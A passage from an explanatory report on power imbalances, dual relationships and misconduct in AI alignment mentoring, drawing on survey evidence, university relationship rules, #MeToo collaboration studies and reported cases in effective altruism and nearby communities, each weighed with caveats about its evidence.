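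Some people face more risk than others in the same place. In the study by Chen and colleagues, gender was the only demographic characteristic that predicted abusive supervision, and women were more likely to experience it. Powell reports that in *Nature*'s 2025 survey, 50% of students who identified as an ethnic minority reported discrimination, compared with 38% of other students. Among 629 employees in higher education, 77% of sexual minorities had experienced gender harassment, compared with 30% of heterosexuals. A programme's average rate could therefore hide a much higher rate among a few of its fellows.

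### Why there is no rate for alignment

A base rate for alignment mentoring would be the share of mentees who experience misconduct over some period. To calculate it, researchers would have to ask a known group of mentees about specific behaviours and record how many answered. The surveys above did this, at best, for students and employees. A survey of effective altruists would only partly help, because it would include many people without a research mentor and leave out alignment researchers outside the movement.

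The academic rate can't be applied directly to fellowships, partly because fellowships are much shorter. Suppose that supervisors bully 10% of students at some point in a four-year PhD. If the risk were the same every week, mentors would bully only about 0.6% of fellows in a twelve-week programme. If the bullying instead always began in the first few weeks, the rate among fellows could be close to 10%. The surveys do not show which assumption is more accurate, and many mentoring relationships continue after the fellowship ends.

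The conditions also differ, in ways that could make misconduct more or less likely. Unlike PhD students, who may rely on their supervisors for money, MATS fellows don't rely on their mentors for it, but they may need their mentors' good opinion more when looking for a job. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

Public cases can't show how common misconduct is either. Five public accounts might represent most of the serious incidents in a field or a tiny fraction of them, and the number of mentees is uncertain because so much supervision is informal. The cases that become known are also unusual. The National Academies cite research on documented university complaints, which involved more physical harassment and more repeat offenders than surveys find. A rise in public accounts could reflect more misconduct, more mentees or a greater willingness to talk.

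A programme could survey its own fellows, but a small cohort gives an imprecise answer. If 60 of 120 fellows responded and six reported bullying by a mentor, the rate among respondents would be 10%, but the rate for the whole cohort could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the others had been bullied, to 55%, if all of them had. Even if all 120 responded and 12 reported bullying, the likely rate for similar cohorts would still range from about 6% to 17% because of chance. Several programmes could narrow that range by asking the same questions and combining the answers. Combining them would also protect respondents, because a mentor with only two fellows could otherwise easily guess which of them had reported him.

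## When do friendship, shared housing or romance between mentor and mentee become a problem?

A personal tie between mentor and mentee becomes a problem when it could sway a professional decision, or when the mentee can't refuse or end it without risking their career. It can also be unfair to other mentees, even if the two people involved are happy. A professional relationship between two people who are also friends, housemates, partners or business associates is usually called a *dual relationship*. Surveys of academic science count harassment and bullying, but not the friendships, shared flats and romances that both people wanted, many of which may do no harm.

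### How work and social life mix

Many alignment researchers work in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. A MATS fellow in Berkeley can live in the programme's housing, eat its meals and spend the day in an office with people who may later hire them. Outside the programmes, some researchers share group houses, go to the same parties and date each other. Someone who had just started working full-time on an effective altruist project was startled that more than half the guests at some social events were professional contacts.

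Close personal ties between mentor and mentee have benefits. A mentee who lives with a researcher can ask over breakfast why an experiment failed, instead of waiting for a weekly meeting. One effective altruist who has worked for friends found it easier to trust them and be honest with them, and was more motivated than usual to do good work. Wise adds that many people value a partner who shares their aims and understands their job. A fellow who has moved abroad for twelve weeks may have no company except the people at work.

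Each kind of tie also carries its own risks.

| Tie | What the mentee may gain | How it can bias the mentor | What the mentee may find hard to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Candid advice and introductions | Overrates a friend's work or avoids criticising it | Favours, such as help with moving house |
| Shared housing | Company and daily access to an expert | Lets a quarrel about rent colour a reference | Late-night work talk, or staying in a house they want to leave |
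| Parties and retreats | Contacts they would not meet at work | Thinks first of the people he saw there | An invitation or a drink |
| Romance or sex | Affection and support | Favours a partner, or holds them back to look fair | An advance, or another month together |
| Joint business | Pay or a share in a company | Has money riding on the mentee's results | Extra unpaid work |

Shared housing deserves particular care because a mentee who lives with their mentor can't get away from them by going home. If the mentor holds the lease, a mentee who falls out with them could lose a supervisor, a reference and a home at once. Programme housing avoids this if mentors have no say in who lives there. Living with the boss was also one issue in the dispute over Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organisation.

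Shared homes carry risks even when no mentor lives in them. Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of complaints about AI group houses, including a report that a woman fled one in California after a resident repeatedly pressured her for sex. These were start-up houses with no known link to alignment programmes. It may also be unclear whose rules apply at parties and in shared offices. In *Discrimination in AI safety*, Lorenz (2026) announced that she and two colleagues would draft recommendations, including codes of conduct for events and co-working spaces.

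### Why the more powerful person misjudges the gap

Wise starts with a small example, a senior effective altruist she knew who hugged people freely at work. The woman took a long time to notice that one junior colleague preferred less contact and probably hadn't felt able to turn the hugs down. The discomfort was hard to see because the power difference that caused it also discouraged the colleague from mentioning it. Wise's impression is that people under about 25 often find it especially hard to say clearly when they are uncomfortable.

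A mentor can also misjudge a romantic advance, where a mistake does more damage. He may feel certain that he would handle a relationship with a mentee responsibly. Wise thinks some people who feel this way are more or less right and others are wrong, so the feeling is not a reliable guide. She suggests asking someone trustworthy to watch the situation from outside.

Power can also shift after a relationship begins. Wise knew two colleagues who considered a fling and decided against it. Their organisation later changed so that one of them managed the other, and both were relieved that they had not had one. Similarly, two fellows might start dating as equals, and a year later one of them could be advising a funder on the other's application.

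Wise points out that the relationship can hold the junior partner back, although people usually worry that it will bring them undeserved help. The senior partner may try so hard to avoid favouritism that they treat the junior partner unfairly. The junior partner may not apply for a job or grant in case it looks like taking advantage, or a conflict-of-interest policy may bar them from working at their partner's organisation. If they succeed, other people may credit the relationship. The junior partner may also find it harder to set limits or to leave.

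Some people in these communities have several partners at once, so the problem can extend to a partner's partner. Wise reports that some effective altruists don't feel comfortable applying to their partner's partner for money. Suppose three people assess a fund's alignment grants, and an applicant is dating one of them, who is also dating a second assessor. If both step out of the decision, the third has to make it alone.

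Wise's argument rests on two claims, that junior people hide discomfort from those who can affect their careers and that nobody can foresee who will have power over whom. It doesn't depend on how often such relationships go wrong. The first claim is likely given Emerson's theory, and the second is hard to deny in a field where mentees become grantmakers within a few years.

### When both people want the relationship

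In early 2023 effective altruists argued about whether members should date each other less, after *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023) reported allegations by seven women of harassment, coercion and sexual assault in the movement. Some objected that what consenting adults do is nobody else's business. Kaufman (2023) answered with a thought experiment in *Consent Isn't Always Enough*.

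A grantmaker is sleeping with someone who runs an organisation that the grantmaker might recommend for funding. Both want the relationship. They understand power dynamics, communicate well and have the best intentions, so any harm that remains can't come from a lack of consent. Kaufman argues that the relationship still harms other people in three ways:

- Other grantees may feel that they have to sleep with grantmakers too, and may hide their reluctance so well that the grantmaker thinks they want to.
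- The donors behind the grantmaker may reasonably suspect that affection has clouded a decision, or that someone traded sex for money.
- If the community accepts such relationships, people with bad intentions may become grantmakers in order to have them.

Since these harms fall on other people, Kaufman concludes that the couple can't decide alone whether their roles are compatible with their relationship. This shows only that a community may have some rules beyond consent, and Kaufman says he does not know what those rules should be. The harms are also not equally certain, since donors have grounds for suspicion as soon as they learn of the relationship, but other grantees will feel pressure only if they think the relationship helped.

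The argument applies to mentoring with little change. If a mentor is dating one of the four fellows in his stream, the other three may wonder whether he would introduce them to more people if they flirted with him. Kaufman and Wise make different arguments, but they are married, so they are not independent observers. Kaufman noted in his post that his wife worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team and that he had not shown her the text.

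One effective altruist defends the overlap between work and social life on the grounds that people who share unusual values will naturally befriend and date each other, and that the resulting trust helps them work together. They argue that anyone who wants to separate the two should first check what the community would lose. They also think it is wrong to stop people from forming relationships they want, and that gentle social pressure is only slightly better than a formal ban, because pressure that works also prevents friendships and relationships that would have made people happy.

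The defender concedes that the overlap creates conflicts of interest and can shut out people who only want to work in the field. They also admit that having friends, partners and clients in one movement once made it hard to think clearly about whether they still agreed with it. A mentee in that position has fewer alternatives in Emerson's sense, because leaving a bad mentor could also mean leaving their friends.

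Kaufman replied that many roles already limit whom someone can date. A charity may forbid its fundraising staff to date major donors, for example, and nobody regards that as a punishment. The defender largely agreed. If a manager and someone on their team fell in love, the defender would congratulate them and find the junior person another manager, since a good partner is harder to replace than a manager. Kaufman answered that some people value their job more than a casual relationship, and that the manager might have abused their position to start the relationship. Someone else pointed out that reassignment may achieve little in a team of five, because the new manager could still report to the junior person's partner.

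The practical disagreement is about whether the two people should give up the supervisory role or the relationship, and whether the organisation is large enough to separate them. Mentoring programmes have an advantage because supervision is short. Waiting until a twelve-week fellowship ends is much easier than staying apart for years, as a manager and an employee might have to. The defender's argument from freedom is therefore weak during a fellowship but much stronger once it is over.

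### The dispute over Bay Area sex parties

In November 2026 a public dispute raised the question of whether a social event can put professional pressure on people even if nobody tells them to attend. *'Horrifying': Meet the Anthropic Researcher Behind Silicon Valley's 'Consensual Non-Consent' Orgies* (Sibarium, 2026) reported on parties where guests agree beforehand that a "no" may be ignored unless they use a safe word. Company filings list an Anthropic researcher as a manager of the business that runs the parties. According to Sibarium, the parties attract a disproportionate number of Anthropic and OpenAI employees, and critics say this puts professional pressure on women in AI to attend. He also reported that at least one woman alleges she was sexually assaulted at one of the parties. Anthropic said it does not comment on individual employees.

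Elizabeth Nolan Brown replied in Reason's *AI orgy gossip gets packaged as #MeToo* (2026) that Sibarium had offered no evidence that anyone at these companies pressured female employees to attend the parties, or that staff discussed them openly at work. She thought the talk of professional pressure made gossip about fairly ordinary kink look like serious news.

The most relevant evidence is a public remark by an independent AI researcher, who said he thought more highly of AI safety experts if he learned that they went. One self-employed person's opinion doesn't show that anyone hires on that basis. But it could make a woman looking for work wonder who else thinks the same way, and according to Kaufman that worry is enough to create pressure. Sibarium wrote that some women report feeling this pressure. None of this shows how many women felt pressured, or that attending ever helped anyone's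 career.

People had raised concerns about the parties before. In *CNC, LSD, and AGI*, Joseph (2024) wrote that an earlier post about them was meant to draw attention to San Francisco's AI culture, not to pry into private lives or shame anyone for their tastes. Joseph had spent several months in the city and felt safe publishing the post only after leaving for Montreal.

### What English universities have to do

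Universities have faced the same problem for much longer, and those in England now have to act on it. The Office for Students, the national regulator, sets out its requirements on harassment and sexual misconduct in *Condition E6*. Universities had until 1 August 2025 to meet all of them, according to the University of Bath.

On relationships between staff and students, a university must take at least one step that could make "a significant and credible difference" in protecting students from conflicts of interest and abuse of power. A ban counts, but a statement of disapproval alone does not.

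The regulator's definition of a ban on intimate relationships covers only "relevant" staff, meaning those with direct academic or other professional responsibility for the student, such as lecturers, project supervisors and personal tutors. Anyone who breaks the ban must face the normal disciplinary process, which can end in dismissal. The ban need not cover couples who were together before it took effect, or before the staff member became responsible for the student. An intimate relationship can be physical, romantic or emotional, and a single sexual encounter counts as one. A supervisor may still comfort a student in distress, but the regulator warns that someone can also build emotional closeness as a form of grooming.

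A university that doesn't want to ban relationships between staff and students can instead require staff disclosure, keep a record of relationships, and ensure that the staff member has no influence over the student's marks or references. It can also change the staff member's duties so that they are no longer responsible for the student. The regulator's examples of what can go wrong would apply equally well to an alignment fellowship. They include a bad reference, a refusal of research funding, and a promise of introductions to people who could advance the student's career.

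The Office for Students originally preferred a register of relationships, but after consulting universities and others, it decided that a ban would generally be more appropriate and effective. Times Higher Education's *Staff-student relationships still permitted, despite guidance* (2026) found that several universities still allowed such relationships a year later. Opponents of a ban say it could leave students more vulnerable, because a student who kept a forbidden relationship secret might feel unable to report abuse within it. In its guidance, the regulator partly addresses this by asking universities to tell students that they won't be penalised for the relationship and can report harassment whether or not the policy allowed the relationship.

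England's Condition E6 applies to registered universities and colleges, so an independent fellowship would normally fall outside it. Some alignment programmes have written their own rules. AI Safety South Africa, for example, has one on romantic advances. A programme that copied the English model would have to decide what happens after a fellowship ends, because the regulator's minimum ban covers only staff who are currently responsible for a student.

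### Four rules and one couple

An invented case shows how much the choice of rule matters. Victor mentors Leila in a fellowship from January to March. They start dating in June, and both want the relationship. In September Leila applies for an $80,000 grant from a fund where Victor is one of three assessors. Hugo, another of Victor's former fellows, applies in the same round.

| Rule | Is the relationship allowed? | Who assesses Leila's application? |
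|---|---|---|
| No rule | Yes | Victor can, and he need not tell anyone |
| Disclosure with recusal | Yes | The other two assessors |
| Ban during supervision | Yes, because it began afterwards | Victor can, unless the fund has its own rule |
| Ban with a one-year cooling-off period | Not until the following March | Victor can, unless the fund has its own rule |

With *no rule*, Victor alone judges whether he is being fair. He may overrate Leila's proposal because he loves her, or mark it down to prove that he is impartial. If Hugo gets nothing and later hears about the relationship, he will have good reason to doubt the result, even if Victor was fair.

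*Disclosure with recusal* means that Victor tells the fund about the relationship and takes no part in the decision on Leila's application. He should step out of Hugo's application too, because a low score for Hugo helps Leila if they are competing for the same money. He also can't act as her referee, so she may need a statement from a co-author or her research manager. Even with these steps, his colleagues still know that Leila is his partner, which could influence their decision.

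Wise describes a similar real case in which two people were considering a relationship, and one worked for a main funder of the field the other hoped to work in. The funder's policy required the senior person to withdraw from any decision about the junior one. Wise offered to help the junior person look for other funders in case they still felt awkward about applying.

Recusal works badly at a fund with a single assessor. Kaufman lists three alternatives: the fund can refuse to consider the applicant, or the grantmaker can resign or give up the relationship. Each has a serious drawback for somebody. A fund could also pay an outside reviewer who is independent of the grantmaker to assess that one application.

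A *ban during supervision* would have protected Leila from January to March, when Victor controlled her project and saw her every week. It would also have reassured Hugo that Victor's interest in his fellows was professional. But it would not have addressed the grant. If Leila had taken a six-month extension with Victor, the ban would still have applied, and the relationship in June would have broken it.

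A *ban with a cooling-off period* extends past the fellowship because a mentor's influence does too. It also makes it harder for Victor to court Leila in February while planning to start dating her in April. However, the programme can do little to enforce the ban beyond declining to invite Victor back, because it doesn't employ Leila or run the fund. If the couple hide the relationship, nobody at the fund will know that Victor should step aside. The length of the period is also arbitrary. If the period is twelve months, a grant application in the thirteenth would raise the same conflict.

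A past romance may still cause problems years later. Wise mentions two people whose friendship had included some romantic or sexual elements years before one became the other's supervisor. The junior person was still uncomfortable about it and feared it was affecting how the supervisor treated them. At the junior person's request, Wise spoke to the supervisor, who later apologised, and both were relieved to have discussed it.

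The most sensible policy seems to be a ban on romance during supervision, followed by disclosure and recusal for as long as either person can affect the other's career. The ban covers the period when the mentor has most control, and the couple has to wait only a few months. Recusal then keeps each of them out of decisions about the other, whenever those come up. A short cooling-off period may be worth adding where the mentor still writes references or decides on extensions. This judgement rests on argument, since none of the evidence here compares outcomes for mentees under different rules.

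Recusal rules should cover close friends and housemates as well as romantic partners. If Victor and Leila were close friends who shared a flat, he would have just as much reason to stay out of her application, even though a ban on intimate relationships might not apply to them. A programme cannot sensibly forbid friendship, but a funder can ask its assessors to name the applicants they live with or know well.

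### What caution can cost

Stricter expectations can also lead senior people to avoid junior ones, which would hurt the mentees the rules should protect. The best-known evidence comes from economics after October 2017, when the #MeToo movement drew worldwide attention to sexual harassment. Gertsberg (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of #MeToo*, studied 83 women in junior tenure-track posts at the top 100 US economics departments. All had received their doctorates in 2014 or later and taken their posts before #MeToo. She used old versions of their CVs to record their co-authors on every new project from 2015 to 2020.

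From 2018 the women started an average of 0.7 fewer projects a year than before. Fewer collaborations with men accounted for 60% of the drop, or about 0.4 projects a year. Fewer collaborations with new male co-authors at the women's own universities accounted for 29% of the drop, and the decline was sharper for senior men. The women didn't make up the difference by working alone or with other women. Junior men at the same universities also worked less with women, but they worked more with other men instead and started as many projects as before.

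Gertsberg attributes the decline to men's fear of accusations. It was concentrated at universities that had both vague harassment policies and many public cases. Collaboration also recovered more strongly after 2020 at universities more exposed to new federal rules that gave accused people more protection. An earlier draft, which covered 58 departments, found no significant decline where policies were clear, according to Times Higher Education.

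#MeToo reached the whole country at once, so the study had no unaffected universities for comparison, and Gertsberg accepts that she can't entirely rule out other causes. The sample is also small, and economists choose their co-authors, whereas a programme assigns mentors to fellows. Women might also have been dropping collaborations that were bad for them, although in the latest version, which also covers finance, Gertsberg finds no evidence that working less with men improved the women's research outcomes. She also finds a smaller decline at universities where both women and men publicly showed more awareness of gender issues.

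Another study, *Economics Coauthorships in the Aftermath of MeToo* (Amano-Patiño, Faraglia and Giannitsarou, 2025), examined working papers in two large economics series from 2004 to 2020. Collaboration between men and women rose overall, with 13.9% more women co-authors per 100 papers written by men, but junior women's share of senior economists' new co-authorships fell by 36.8%. The two studies' findings differ for women in general but match for junior women starting to work with senior people, the group most like mentees.

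There is also evidence of benefits. Hsieh, Low and Zhang concluded in *Social Movement and Gender Disparities in Promotions* that #MeToo helped reduce gender gaps in promotion. None of these studies tested a ban on relationships. They measured the effects of #MeToo, which changed many things at once, including how likely people were to report harassment.

If fear of breaking an unclear rule is part of the cause, a programme can reduce that fear with specific rules. It could forbid mentors from making romantic or sexual advances to current mentees, and state just as plainly that they may meet a mentee alone, have lunch together and write a paper together. A mentor who takes only his male fellows to lunch because he fears a complaint is also treating the women in his stream unfairly.

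## What has been reported in AI safety and the communities around it?

The best-known accounts of misconduct around AI safety date from 2023 and concern effective altruism, the rationalist community and the Bay Area's AI scene more than alignment mentoring. The case of Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who also mentored junior colleagues, has the strongest evidence. He admitted expressing attraction to several women in ways he regretted, and the boards of two charities later found that his actions had caused substantial harm. Most of the other accounts are still allegations.

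### Seven women in TIME

In February 2023, TIME reported seven women's allegations of sexual misconduct after interviewing more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts with other people involved, with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents and screenshots from the time. These checks make it less likely that the women invented their stories later, but they can't establish what happened when two people were alone.

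Many of the women stayed anonymous because a small number of people and organisations controlled the jobs they might want. Many also asked TIME not to name the men.

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan, who gave her name, said that men at informal gatherings had tried three times in one year to persuade her to join a group of people in polyamorous relationships, in which partners agree that each may have other partners, and that they shamed or pressured her when she declined. In November 2022, after harassment that she chose not to describe publicly, she wrote on a forum for effective altruists that the movement's culture was hostile to women. One reply called her post "bigoted" against polyamorous people, and she eventually took it down. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later said that it had also seen many supportive replies and had contacted her to ask if she wanted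 to tell it more.

Another woman was an undergraduate when she met a man who had held significant roles at two organisations linked to the movement. He was speaking at a conference and invited her to dinner after she answered his maths questions correctly. She recalled that he asked her age and then quickly suggested she join his polyamorous relationship. A third woman said that a prominent man in AI, nearly twice her age, told her over dinner that "pedophilic relationships" were a good way to pass on knowledge. Her roommate confirmed that she had described the incident. Another woman alleged that the same man once tried to start a sexual act with her while she was asleep. CEA's team wasn't certain who he was, but one of the accounts resembled an earlier public accusation against a man it had banned from its events for almost five years.

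Several of the women blamed the popularity of polyamory, which they thought encouraged influential men to recruit younger women. TIME acknowledged that many people, including many women, happily choose such relationships, and it had no current data on how common they were in the movement. One effective altruist argued that the risk comes from being open to new partners, since people in a closed relationship of any size don't proposition others. The article can't settle that question because it doesn't compare groups.

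The longest story in the article is about a shared house in San Francisco. About a third of the residents were effective altruists, and a man and a woman led it together. In late 2021 the man's ex-girlfriend accused him of sexual misconduct. His co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned on the co-leader. The man denied both women's allegations. He said his ex-girlfriend had accused him only months after a messy breakup, and that the co-leader was using the allegations to keep control of the house.

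The residents discussed what to do in a shared document. One of them wrote that 1–10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and that the chance of living with someone who had done something horrible was therefore between 27% and 96%. Those figures match the chance that at least one of about 31 randomly chosen people has ever assaulted anyone (1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27% and 1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96%). But the residents had to decide about one man whom two women had accused, and the rate in the general population was a poor guide in his case.

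A resident also suggested a mediator, a product manager known in the community for handling such disputes. The female co-leader recalled the mediator saying that the worst possible outcome would be destroying the man's career, and that the women should never go to the police. The mediator told TIME that others had misrepresented her words. She said she often advised against involving the police because it could retraumatise people, and that she talked about careers to predict what an accused man might do to save his. She also said she believed the women. In a separate case, while dating a man accused of sexual coercion, she recommended coaching for him, although she did not consider that an official mediation.

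Wise told TIME that she had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to more serious allegations. The number of complaints per member can't be calculated because the movement has no membership list.

### Owen Cotton-Barratt

One of the seven women said that an influential effective altruist had arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she was surprised to be expected to stay at his home, and that when she arrived he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. Cotton-Barratt said publicly that he was the man, and apologised.

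He had been on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that housed CEA, since 2020. The remaining board members, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced that he had resigned on 11 February 2023 and that they were commissioning an independent law firm to investigate. The incident had happened more than five years earlier, and the woman had reported it to Wise in 2021.

Cotton-Barratt disputed the context more than the remark itself. He wrote that he and the woman were friends experimenting with being unusually direct, including about sex. He had suggested her for the job but did not work for the organisation and took no part in its decision. He later said that the act happened before she reached his house, and that telling her about it had been very poor judgement. He also said that on four other occasions he had expressed attraction to someone in a way he regretted.

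His statement also contains a clear example of how a senior person can misread a junior one. He wrote in a draft that he and the woman had talked about "feelings of mutual attraction". When he showed her the draft, she told him that this had not been her experience. He concluded that his power had been obvious to her but not to him, that she had felt pressure to match his tone, and that it had been unreasonable to expect her to be honest about how she felt. This supports Wise's argument that junior people hide their discomfort, but it isn't independent evidence, because her essay on power dynamics was partly based on this case.

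The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, two other people and several women, and read messages from the time. In 2024 the boards of Effective Ventures UK and its American sister charity published their conclusions:

- Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and several of them were upset by it.
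- Some of this happened after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate.
- In at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop.
- Some of the women could not easily avoid him. One was staying at his house.
- He stepped out of at least one professional decision because of a conflict of interest, but he did not acknowledge such conflicts consistently.

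Cotton-Barratt called the overall impression broadly accurate and said his actions had been wrong and harmful, although the finding about repeated contact had confused him. Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, because the witnesses wanted to stay anonymous. Outsiders can't check the evidence, and the boards advised readers to give the findings less weight than they would with all the details. Still, Cotton-Barratt mostly accepts the findings, which makes them much stronger evidence than a press report alone.

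The boards banned him from their charities' activities, including jobs, events and shared offices, for two years from his resignation. They required him to take training on sexual misconduct before returning and reserved the right to veto grants to him in the meantime. He had already paused new mentoring, funding recommendations and event organising. In December 2023 he said he was cautiously resuming some professional activities.

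The boards also criticised how CEA's community health team had handled his case. Wise was his friend, and the team had no clear policy on conflicts of interest or on when to tell the boards. She spoke to him and some of his colleagues in 2021, and the woman thanked her for her help. But she did not alert the full boards until TIME published its article. The boards found no clear evidence that friendship had biased her, and they decided against disciplinary action. Wise apologised. When someone asked whether the boards would ever have acted without the article, she replied that she hoped she would eventually have recognised the need to tell them, but might not have.

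This is the public case closest to research mentoring, since Cotton-Barratt mentored researchers and could influence careers. The boards described the power gaps as "sometimes formal and sometimes informal" but did not say whether any of the women were his mentees.

Effective altruists also disagreed about how much Cotton-Barratt's good reputation should count. One colleague wrote that, after talking with him for hours, he did not think Cotton-Barratt was a predator and attributed the behaviour to difficulty modelling other people's emotions. Someone else replied that a skilled manipulator who charmed men and harassed women would have made the same impression on that colleague. A third person thought the colleague's view still had some value because it could help rule out other explanations. The second person has the better argument on the main question, because praise from an equal is weak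 evidence of how someone treats people with less power, which the equal has rarely seen.

### Eight women in Bloomberg

In March 2023 Bloomberg published an article based partly on interviews with eight women about harassment and abuse among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five women alleged sexual assault or other sexual misconduct. Three women are named in both the TIME and Bloomberg articles, so the two articles describe the experiences of fewer than 15 people.

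In the allegation most relevant to alignment careers, a woman who asked Bloomberg not to identify her said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her. After she confronted him, she said, employers withdrew job offers, conferences cancelled her talks, and organisers took back invitations to AI events. She also said that others told her such allegations harmed progress on AI safety. If the researcher or his allies caused those losses because she had confronted him, that was retaliation, but her account alone can't show why each employer or organiser changed its mind.

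Bloomberg also described an older case at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. In 2018 two people accused a man who had volunteered and worked for CFAR of abusing them during relationships with him, when they were 19 and he was about twice their age. They said he used drugs and emotional manipulation to pressure them into extreme sexual situations. A CFAR committee circulated a summary of its investigation into earlier claims. The summary largely cleared him and described him as an "ally". After an outcry, CFAR apologised for a "terribly inadequate" response, disbanded the committee and banned him from its events. He did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. CFAR's apology was for its handling of the matter and doesn't establish what happened in the relationships.

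### Lucretia's essay

Later in 2023 an AI researcher published a long essay under the pseudonym Lucretia. She wrote that she was one of the women who had spoken to TIME, so her essay should not count as an additional case. It adds a description of how someone can depend on a person who has no formal authority over them.

She alleges that a man who worked on AI safety sexually abused her and harassed other women at machine learning conferences. She says he studied books that teach men to treat a woman's refusal as a step towards consent. She stayed at his house when she came to Silicon Valley to look for work in AI, because she had very little money and knew few other people there. He also knew influential AI researchers, and she was afraid that if she told anyone, he would use those contacts to discredit her before her career had begun.

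She eventually reported him to people in his community, hoping they would handle it discreetly, as a company might. Instead, she says, he told influential researchers that she was vindictive and had mental health problems. He also paid a self-described "EA coach" to investigate, and the coach declared him innocent. Some alignment researchers speculated that she was mentally ill or exaggerating. She also alleges that the man and his supporters retaliated against people who took her side.

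The essay gives only her side, and she does not name the man because she fears further retaliation. Some of her wider claims, such as her comparison of Silicon Valley to a network of people like Harvey Weinstein, go well beyond what one person could have observed. She has much better evidence for how the experience affected her. She left AI safety for a long time and came to associate the goal of controlling advanced AI with the man's wish to control women. She wrote that her experience is better described as that of a woman in AI than of a woman in effective altruism, and that she was unsure whether it was typical of either effective altruism or AI safety.

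### The Nonlinear dispute

The dispute over Nonlinear, which helps to start AI safety projects, was mainly about work, pay and living with an employer. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who works on the LessWrong website, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, based mostly on the complaints of two former employees he called Alice and Chloe. Both had lived with people who ran the organisation. Chloe then wrote in a public comment that Nonlinear had put all kinds of obstacles in her way. She said that before Pace's post, talking about her experiences had been painful and frightening because she never knew whom she could safely tell.

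Pace warned readers that he had searched for negative information about Nonlinear's cofounders and had not tried to give a balanced picture. He suggested they first imagine the worst credible things he was likely to find, then change their opinion only as far as his findings were worse or better than that. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because few readers know what a determined search would turn up about an ordinary employer.

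Nonlinear quickly said it disputed 85 of the post's claims. In its later, detailed reply, Nonlinear pointed out that the complaints came mostly from two of its 21 employees, who it said wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted. It also attacked the credibility of one of them, saying she had accused 28 people of abuse, including most of her previous employers. It added that it had empathy for her and had believed her at first.

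The dispute over pay is an example of how hard the details are to settle. Nonlinear said it had offered a stipend with all expenses paid, explained this during the interviews, and estimated the value of the whole package at about $70,000 a year. One of the former employees had told Pace that nobody had added up the package's actual cost. Nonlinear replied that it had calculated the cost, that it was more than $70,000, and that it had shown her the result. Nonlinear first said that it had compared the package to a salary only once, in passing, but later added that a job advertisement had also given a range of $60,000 to $100,000.

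Even by Nonlinear's account, much of the pay was covered expenses rather than cash. An employee can't save a free room or a flight to pay the rent after she leaves. In Emerson's terms, this makes her more dependent on her employer than someone who earns $70,000 in cash, even if the employer spends the same amount on both and treats her well.

Alice also had a casual relationship with one of the cofounders, according to Pace. One of his interviewees said that neither of the former employees was worried about that relationship, and that both wanted to protect that cofounder from consequences. Alice complained instead that another cofounder had objected to her being polyamorous and had become increasingly cold towards her.

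Nonlinear's best point is that 19 employees made no such complaints. But people who worked remotely or lived elsewhere could not have had the same experience. One effective altruist observed that some of Nonlinear's defenders had never lived with its founders while working under them. The attack on one woman's credibility is relevant to claims that rest on her word alone but has little bearing on Chloe's account.

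Becker (2023) argued that the selection of evidence may have skewed the account both against Nonlinear and in its favour. Pace was looking for bad news, but he also had reason to leave out stories that were less objective or harder to prove. He ended his investigation on 15 September, before Nonlinear published its detailed reply. The two sides agree on some of the living and pay arrangements but disagree about whether anyone was mistreated.

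### How the cases compare

| Account | Status | Mentoring, employment or funding tie |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's advances | Mostly admitted, and confirmed by two boards after an outside investigation | He suggested one woman for a job; the boards found formal and informal power gaps |
| CEA's handling of that complaint | Mistakes found by the boards and admitted by Wise | He sat on the board of the charity that housed her employer |
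| CFAR, 2018 | Abuse alleged; CFAR admitted an inadequate response and banned the man | He volunteered and worked for CFAR; no work tie to his accusers reported |
| San Francisco house | Alleged by two women, denied by the man | None reported, but the co-leaders ran the house together |
| Other accounts in TIME | Alleged, with some corroboration | Some of the men were influential; no formal tie reported |
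| Woman who lost job offers, in Bloomberg | Alleged anonymously | None specified; he was a prominent researcher in her field |
| Lucretia's essay (overlaps with TIME) | Alleged under a pseudonym | None formal, but she relied on him for housing and feared his contacts |
| Nonlinear | Disputed | Employment, with shared housing |

The list is incomplete. For example, it leaves out a harassment case at CEA itself. A call for incident reports in October 2026 may reveal other cases.

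Many of these cases involved housing. Cotton-Barratt's guest, Lucretia and Nonlinear's two former employees all stayed with someone who could affect their careers, and the dispute in San Francisco took place inside a shared home. In several cases, the person who handled a complaint had a personal stake in it. Wise was a friend of the man whose case she handled, the mediator in one case reported by TIME was dating the accused man, and Lucretia says the man she accused paid the person who investigated him. People also worried about losing someone useful to the cause. CFAR's committee praised the accused man as an ally, and Bloomberg's anonymous source was told that her allegations were bad for AI safety.

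These patterns are suggestive, but the accounts overlap, so repeated reports are not all independent evidence. An outside law firm and a detailed public admission by the accused appear only in Cotton-Barratt's case, and only the Nonlinear dispute was mainly about employment.

### Objections to this evidence

Some effective altruists complained that the press had blamed their movement for events in the rationalist community or in Silicon Valley generally. They also pointed out that some of Bloomberg's cases were years old and that organisations had already banned the men. The objection about misplaced blame applies even more strongly to alignment mentoring, since none of these accounts clearly describes a mentor mistreating a mentee in a fellowship. The accounts therefore can't show that fellowships are dangerous, or that current programmes would respond as badly as CFAR did in 2018. They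 do show that people in and around this field have had power over others without supervising them, and that some of them didn't notice it. A mentor has that informal power too, as well as control over the mentee's project.

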